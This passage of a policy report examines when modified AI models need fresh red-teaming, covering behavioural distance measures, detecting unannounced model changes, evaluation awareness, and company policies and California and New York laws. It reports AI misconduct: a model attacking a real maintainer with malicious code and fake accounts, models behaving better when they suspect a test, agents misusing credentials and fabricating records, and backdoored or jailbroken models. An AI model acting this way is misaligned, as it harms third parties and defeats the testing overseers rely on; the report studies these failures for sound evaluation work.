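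## Measuring how far a model's behaviour has moved

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study on how to identify new models by comparing behaviour instead of counting compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They propose ways to measure how far its behaviour has moved and leave the cut-off to policymakers. They are outside experts, and the study does not state the Commission's position, although the Commission says the series it belongs to informed the July guidelines.

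The proposed measures apply no matter who made the change. A provider's own update could therefore produce a new model, which can't happen under the guidelines. Testing both versions and comparing the results measures a change directly. Predicting the change from facts about the modification, such as how much data went into it, takes fewer resources.

### Comparing abilities and individual answers

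One direct method is to compare capability profiles of each version. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* names four domains to profile and recommends grading test questions by difficulty. A model's level in a domain depends on how its success rate falls as the questions get harder. The table gives invented profiles for a model and two modified versions.

| Domain | Original | Version A | Version B |
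|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Sum of the differences from the original (L1 distance) | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Largest single difference (L∞ distance) | | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Version A has moved further by the sum, but version B has moved further by the largest difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it adds up over successive updates. If two updates each raise reasoning by 0.3, the total distance is 0.6, so a developer can't hide a large change by splitting it into small ones. This works only if each update is compared with the original and later updates don't reverse earlier ones.

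The main weakness of these profiles for security testing is that they measure what a model can do but not what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave that for future work. Without one, some of Kadadekar's compressed models might appear unchanged even though they refuse far fewer harmful requests.

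The other direct method compares answers to individual questions. For multiple-choice questions, the study recommends a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probability agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 85% of the time. Two unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). Expected agreement is 65.3%, and κ is about 0.57. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no higher than chance would produce. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which many commercial services don't provide.

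Comparing capability profiles and comparing individual answers can give opposite results, since two versions may have equal abilities but get different questions wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for the AI Act because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. Individual answers seem more useful for deciding whether to repeat security testing, because an attacker may need only one prompt that works and a tester can choose questions that concentrate on attacks. The study sets no threshold for either method.

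### Predicting the change from how it was made

Testing both versions thoroughly takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, meaning facts about the modification that might predict its effect. The available proxies depend on the kind of modification.

| Modification | Money and compute | Amount and variety of data | Strength of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Size of the update, number of weights changed |
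| Distillation (training a model to imitate another) | Yes | Yes | The same, plus features of the imitated model |
| Unlearning (removing information from a model) | Yes | Yes | Strength of the unlearning |
| Pruning (removing weights) | Yes | Depends on the method | Strength of the pruning |
| Quantisation | No | No | Strength of the rounding |

The last row is a problem for any threshold based on compute, including the Commission's one third, because a quantised copy would never reach it. Compute is also an unreliable measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone, takes less compute than retraining every weight. And adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of training can have very different effects.

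Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want regulators to establish the link between the proxy and behaviour by experiment for the most common methods. A researcher would apply one method at several strengths to several models, measure how far each capability profile moves, and check whether the proxy predicts the distance. If it does, the regulator can convert a threshold for behaviour into a threshold for the proxy. As an example, they suggest compressing three older models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, but they did not run this experiment. The proxy might not predict changes in refusals, because the effect in Kaya's experiments depended on the pattern of the rounding errors.

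The study also lists changes that can't alter a model's behaviour, such as moving it to different chips or using a faster method of calculation, provided the results stay identical. Providers can't assume they will, as Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 showed.

The study excludes system prompts and tools because they change the system around the model. That exclusion is suitable for deciding who counts as a model's provider, but a retailer that used these measures alone would miss the addition of a refund tool.

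### An unchanged score with 60 changed verdicts

Suppose the retailer sends the same 1,000 attack prompts to the old and new versions of its assistant. Each version blocks 950 of them, so the headline result is 95% both times. The individual results might look like this:

| | New version blocks | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocked | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version failed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
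| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The verdict has changed for 60 prompts, or 6%. More importantly, the old version blocked 30 of the 50 attacks that now succeed. If the retailer had added special protection against the 50 attacks that succeeded before, 30 of those attacks would now be blocked anyway, and the protection would not have been designed for the 30 new ones.

The two versions agree on 94% of the prompts, but two unrelated systems that each block 95% would agree on 90.5% by chance. CAPA corrects for this chance agreement, giving κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which is low for two versions of the same assistant.

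Some of the 60 changes may be noise, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and 6% is within the range that Kaya found for nearly identical copies. The retailer can check by sending the prompts to the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 55 prompts, the update has probably done little, but if they differ on only ten, it has changed something. Running the 60 prompts several more times on both versions would then show which changes persist and which were due to chance.

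This comparison also gives a minimum for any threshold, because an unchanged model will fail if the threshold is lower than the old version's disagreement with itself. How far above that minimum to set it is still a choice, as Pacchiardi and colleagues say of their own measures. The retailer could reasonably tolerate more new rude replies than new leaks of customers' addresses. It should decide before it sees the results, when it is less tempted to pick a threshold that the update passes.

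A perfect score also doesn't prove that an attack never succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. So after 300 tries without a success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 tries without a success.

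The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and resemble the attacks the assistant will face. Three hundred rewordings of one trick provide much less evidence than 300 different tricks. A fixed set of prompts also goes out of date as attackers invent new methods, and a developer may have trained the model on those prompts.

A tester can keep the fixed set for comparing versions and add new attacks each time. The tester also has to run the new attacks on the old version to tell whether the update introduced a weakness or the weakness was already there. OpenAI makes a similar division, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). It uses fixed tests to compare models and catch regressions, and gives AI agents a large compute budget to search for other failures. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials to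 finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user.

### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

The retailer can compare two versions of a model only if it knows the model has changed. Researchers have developed ways to detect a change from a service's replies alone. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did influential early work on this, finding significant shifts in a third of the machine learning services they tested. Their paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on a range of benchmarks. But benchmarks are an expensive way to watch for changes, and they cover only a small part of what people ask.

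Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a statistical comparison of two piles of text. One pile comes from a reference copy of the model and the other from the service. The tester lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. The distance between the piles is

(average match within the first) + (average match within the second) − 2 × (average match between them)

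If the service runs the reference model, answers from different piles should match as often as answers from the same pile, and the distance should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies in a median of 77.4% of trials. Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. The test also detected a fine-tuned Llama model in more than half of trials after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts were Wikipedia paragraphs for the model to continue.

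In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and a few were as far from the original as a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. All of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

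The same test can expose resellers who don't supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three unofficial services and found that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" answered science and mathematics questions differently from OpenAI's own. According to the paper, a service that passes may still not be supplying the advertised model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

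Two newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends a service the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

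In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using prompts for which two possible first words are equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so that the model gives only one of them. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 commercial services.

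| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | First word of the reply to 5 prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed copy as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores come from tests on deliberately altered open models with at most nine billion weights, except that the last row used a different set of models. Many of the alterations were tiny, but the method based on tied prompts scored 0.87 even when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

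Both teams then watched commercial services. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms that in one of them, the company redirected the name of a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a newer model with 14 billion. In more than four months of hourly tracking, the rate of likely changes varied between providers, with 2.2 a year per service at Fireworks, for example, and 0.8 at Chutes.

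*You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers share the work of monitoring models through community observatories, which would collect text from popular models and announce when one had changed. The paper's statistical test can also detect subtle prompt injection.

An alarm from any of these methods shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether security has worsened. New chips can trigger one as easily as new weights. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence about security, because a provider could relax a filter that acts only on harmful requests and the reply to "x" would probably stay the same. The retailer can best use an alarm as a signal to rerun its 1,000 attacks on a model whose name hasn't changed.

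### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In July 2026, during a cyber security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted.

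AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. As a regression test, this shows a very large improvement.

But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to reason that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its behaviour on the real internet might differ.

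Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Success depended on the purpose a model inferred for the test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they inferred it correctly, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the genuine warnings as an attack.

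If an update changes how often a model recognises a test, retesting with the same prompts no longer measures the same thing in both versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results tentative, but any tester can copy the method. If the added line changes the new version's results much more than the old one's, the tester should distrust a comparison of the two versions.

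Developers could publish such measurements. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse.

The other remedy is to make tests more like real use. The retailer could replay past conversations with the customers' details removed. OpenAI warns that even this can fail if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent, and that each generation of models is better at detecting such inconsistencies. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation, because Mythos 5 used the same suspicion to justify attacking a real person.

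### Whether a cheap screen can decide when to test

Deciding whether an updated model needs testing can itself require testing. A common solution is to run a small screen after every update and call in the red team only if the screen finds something. The earlier formula for when a retest is worth its cost shows how good the screen has to be.

Take the earlier example of the assistant that can issue refunds, with a 1% chance of a new weakness, a possible loss of £5 million and a full retest that costs £20,000. Suppose that a screen catches 80% of such weaknesses and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound updates. After a clean result, the chance of a weakness is

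(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22%

After a clean result, the expected loss falls from £50,000 to about £11,200, so the retailer can skip the full retest. About one update in nine would fail the screen and go to the red team. If the screen caught only half of the weaknesses, the expected loss after a clean result would be about £27,900, and the retailer would need the full retest anyway. With these figures, the screen has to catch at least 64% of weaknesses for a clean result to justify skipping the full retest.

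The circularity now applies to the screen instead of the update, because the retailer has to know how much the screen misses. Fully retesting a few updates that passed would help, but if only one update in 100 has a weakness, the retailer would need years to learn much. A quicker way is to weaken some copies of the model on purpose and count how many the screen catches. Training the model on Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples would produce one such copy. Their model with a secret phrase would be a harder test, which most screens would fail.

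The screen also has to resemble the assistant's real work. AISI's researchers replayed the July incident after adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when allowed to continue the task. Even when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The model would have passed a quick questionnaire. The retailer would learn more by connecting its assistant to a dummy refund system and trying to persuade it to issue refunds it shouldn't.

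Even a good screen can't detect an increase in the damage an existing weakness could do. The red team should therefore test the assistant when the retailer first adds the refund tool, even if the assistant answers all 1,000 attack prompts exactly as before.

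## Company policies and US state laws on modified frontier models

The companies that train the most capable models can largely decide for themselves when a modified model needs red-teaming, much as a retailer can when it tests its own assistant. California now requires these companies to report on modified models, and New York soon will. Both states use the phrase "substantially modified", but they ask the largest developers to describe when a model meets that description.

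### California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

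The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large developer, meaning one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows the developer to include this information in a system card, the document in which AI companies usually describe a new model's tests and risks.

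California's law on frontier models doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must describe how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Both large and smaller frontier developers must publish a report on a substantially modified model, but the smaller ones don't have to explain how they decide which models qualify.

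California could have borrowed an existing definition from AB 2013, a state law on training data that took effect on the same day and also covers substantial modifications. According to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, these include new versions, new releases and other material changes to a system's functionality or performance. That definition is also vague in places, but a company could hardly conclude from it that a new release with better performance didn't count.

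Leaving the definition to the developer still improves on the British Code, because the developer's definition becomes binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If its framework promised a new report after any retraining, the developer would have to publish one.

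A developer can weaken the reporting requirement by writing a loose criterion or loosening a strict one. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. So it could apparently relax the criterion, release an updated model without a report, and publish the new criterion a few weeks later.

The act also requires a large developer to report on a modified model, but this does not itself require new testing. The report summarises whatever assessments the developer's own framework called for. If the framework allows the developer to rely on the previous model's results, it can use those results in the report on the modified model.

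The act's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold covers the compute used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and its developer updates it three times, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. The third update brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the model a frontier model although none of the updates was large. The European Commission's one-third test has no rule for adding up successive changes.

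However, the 10²⁶ threshold may exclude many leading models. IT之家 reported that, according to a December 2026 statement by Anthropic, most of the Claude models released that year used less compute. The duty to report on modified models may therefore not cover them, although Anthropic publishes system cards for its new models anyway. From 2027, the California Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model every year, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its review does not cover the definition of "substantially modified", where outside verification would be at least as useful.

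The act also covers a narrow range of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Neither the act nor the EU code would cover a leak of the retailer's customer data.

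In mid-November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, a frontier developer, over accusations that do not depend on when an update becomes substantial. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, during an investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also describes wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law.

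### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original RAISE Act did not require a transparency report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment added a requirement mirroring California's, also triggered by a new or substantially modified frontier model. As in California, a developer's framework covers when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

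Businesses like the retailer are exempt because companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They may benefit from reading a provider's report but don't have to write one.

The most important difference from California is that New York will have an office, within its Department of Financial Services, to implement the act. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office can adopt rules and regulations as needed. It might therefore define a substantial modification, or at least specify what a developer's own criterion must contain. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only to recognise federal incident-reporting requirements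 that are equivalent to the state's.

### How the companies moved from numbers to judgement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had voluntary policies on dangerous capabilities before either state acted. The policies mainly cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, mount a serious cyberattack or automate AI research. Early versions of all three policies used a numerical threshold to decide when to test a model again.

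| Policy | Increase in effective compute that called for new tests | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months of accumulated improvements |

Effective compute adjusts the raw number of operations for better algorithms. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer uses three times as much compute in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes

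ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years

or about seven and a half months. Anthropic's six-month limit would usually have come first.

The multiples improve on the Commission's one-third test by counting better methods as well as more training. But the companies chose 2, 4 and 6 for supposedly the same purpose, which suggests that none of them had a firm basis for its choice. Anthropic's 2023 policy also relied on a sixfold margin of effective compute between the level at which its tests would raise a warning and the level it considered dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict the effects of such an increase with its methods.

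In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) explains that it changed the interval to six months because the shorter one could lead to rushed, lower-quality tests. A late test that finds a dangerous ability is more useful than an on-time test that misses it, but a company could use the same argument to postpone tests indefinitely.

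Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold and six-month triggers. A new model that met neither trigger was not "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model, and needed no further testing under the policy. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3.0, which it presented as a response to more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

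Anthropic gives two main reasons for the new approach. The first is that AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so it now tries to make a reasoned case about risk. The second is that one company can't keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions. Only the first reason bears on when to retest, because competitors' lack of precautions doesn't reduce Anthropic's need to understand its own updates.

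Another reason is that knowing precisely when to run tests is less useful if the tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly released models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Between reports, two events require a separate analysis of a single model:

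- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

A modest update can wait about seven months to be covered by a Risk Report. Each report covers the models in service on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may not appear until six months after the current one. A model that Anthropic releases the day after the cutoff date would have to wait for the next report. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models, so the public would have some information in the meantime, but the company's overall argument about risk could be about seven months out of date.

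OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI's examples include an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. They also include a significant change in access to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. These criteria are a better trigger than compute for changes that involve no training by OpenAI.

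OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document meant to satisfy SB 53, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The nearest equivalent is a commitment to update a model's report when something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks, but OpenAI limits this to models subject to the EU's AI Act. For updated models in general, OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to see whether a fuller response is necessary. California asks OpenAI to explain how it decides when a model is substantially modified, but that explanation is hard to find in these passages.

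The framework is also slightly looser than the EU code on which it draws. The code's exemption requires that a model's tendencies and opportunities to act be unchanged, as well as its capabilities, whereas OpenAI's requires only that capabilities not change materially. An update that left a model equally capable but more likely to help an attacker would apparently qualify for OpenAI's exemption.

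Google DeepMind also moved from numbers to judgement. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it assesses the risks of a new frontier model before the first external release, and reassesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The words "meaningful" and "material" leave the company about as much discretion as "major" does in the British Code.

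### Dangerous abilities and weak defences

These triggers mostly respond to a model becoming more capable, but an update can also weaken a model's defences without adding any ability.

The two combine in a simple way. The share of attacks that give someone useful help is roughly

(share that get past the defences) × (share of the resulting answers that are good enough to help)

Suppose 3% of attacks on a model succeed, and 20% of the answers they produce are good enough to help with a dangerous project. Attackers then get useful help in 0.6% of attempts. An update that makes the model more knowledgeable might double the share of good answers to 40%, raising the rate of useful help to 1.2%. An update that weakens the model's defences without changing its knowledge might let 9% of attacks succeed, raising the rate to 1.8%. Only the first update would set off a capability trigger, though the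 second adds more risk.

A tripling of successful attacks is plausible. Franco's attacks succeeded about three times as often against Claude Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, although the newer attacking model may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic's current policy addresses defences through continuing work and does not set a trigger for retesting. For models that could help people with a basic technical background make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters, red teaming, payments to outsiders who find flaws, and monitoring for new jailbreaks. It also commits to following the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or disclosing noteworthy departures from them, generally in the next report. This continuing work suits attacks that appear without any update, but a customer who has just moved to a new version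 would learn more from a direct comparison of how well the old and new versions resist attacks.

The right point of comparison also depends on what is being tested. For dangerous abilities, it makes sense to compare a new model with the most capable one the company has already assessed, since a weaker model is unlikely to enable anything worse. For resistance to attack, the tester should compare the new model with the one it replaces. The retailer might be using a small model that is far less capable than the company's best but still easier to trick than the small model it replaced last month.

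### Five releases near the line

OpenAI released **GPT-4.1** to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI reported, however, that it solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, up from 33.2% for GPT-4o.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety tests. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3.

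Heidecke's answer is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because OpenAI had already assessed o3, but it does not address resistance to attack. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. A business moving from GPT-4o needed to know this and could not have learned it from the comparison with o3.

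SB 53 would now settle part of the argument over which models count as frontier models, because its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold applies regardless of what developers call their models. Instead, developers now have discretion over whether an updated model is substantially modified.

**Claude Opus 4.1.** Anthropic released this successor to Claude Opus 4 on 5 August 2025 and published an addendum to Opus 4's system card. Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, two percentage points more than Opus 4. Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 met neither the fourfold nor the six-month criterion, so its policy did not require new tests of dangerous capabilities. It ran a set of automated tests anyway and kept the same level of protection as for Opus 4.

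Anthropic also repeated tests of how the model responds to prohibited requests. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of them, up from 97.27%, so failures fell by more than half. Most of these were plain requests, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker. The addendum is still a good example of how to report a small update, because readers could see which tests Anthropic had repeated and why it had not done a full assessment. However, they had to take Anthropic's word that the criteria were not met.

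**Claude Opus 4.6.** When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than a multiple of effective compute, which only Anthropic could calculate, because they had a named model to compare against. The promise was still limited, since Anthropic decided what "clearly" meant.

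OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in the same month. Despite the small change in version number, it was the first model that OpenAI put in the "high" category for cyber security risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by models in that category, and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of releasing the model without them. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which obliges a large developer to follow its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

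OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and had clarified its reading in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led public benchmarks of independent work.

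The dispute was about safeguards, and nobody suggested that OpenAI had failed to test the model. But the dispute still shows how much a company can decide for itself under a law that enforces the company's own rules. OpenAI wrote the criterion, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disputed that the wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

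**Claude Mythos 5.2.** Anthropic reran its alignment audit for this point release in autumn 2026 and compared the results with those of three earlier models. Under version 3.4, a point release does not require a new company-wide Risk Report unless Anthropic considers the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Otherwise, the existing analysis carries over until the next scheduled report. This arrangement is sensible as long as the new model's tests can show when the old analysis no longer applies. To check the part of the analysis that depends on jailbreak defences, those tests would have to include new attacks.

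### Whether a developer should classify its own updates

The companies have a reasonable case for relying on judgement. A developer knows what it changed, which an outsider usually doesn't, and can direct its testers to the abilities most likely to have changed. Fixed rules also become outdated. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that a deadline can make tests worse, and after reviewing the first year of its policies, the company wrote that they needed more flexibility. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the act lets developers choose how to implement safety measures. It also supports a federal law under which developers would update system cards for substantially modified models.

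Anthropic suggests that a developer could provide a single analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. If five versions differ only slightly, five nearly identical reports would take up testers' time and might make readers less likely to notice the important one.

The critics' main argument is that the company deciding whether an update is substantial has an incentive to decide that it isn't, because it pays for the tests, loses sales if the release is late and is embarrassed by a bad result. Even a conscientious team with an ambiguous result and a launch date may prefer the interpretation that lets it proceed.

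Flexibility also makes promises less dependable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and wrote that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A numerical trigger might be crude, but outsiders could notice its removal more easily than a gradual change in what a company means by "significantly more capable".

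Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. It writes in version 3.4 that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would ultimately like third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the analyses in the meantime.

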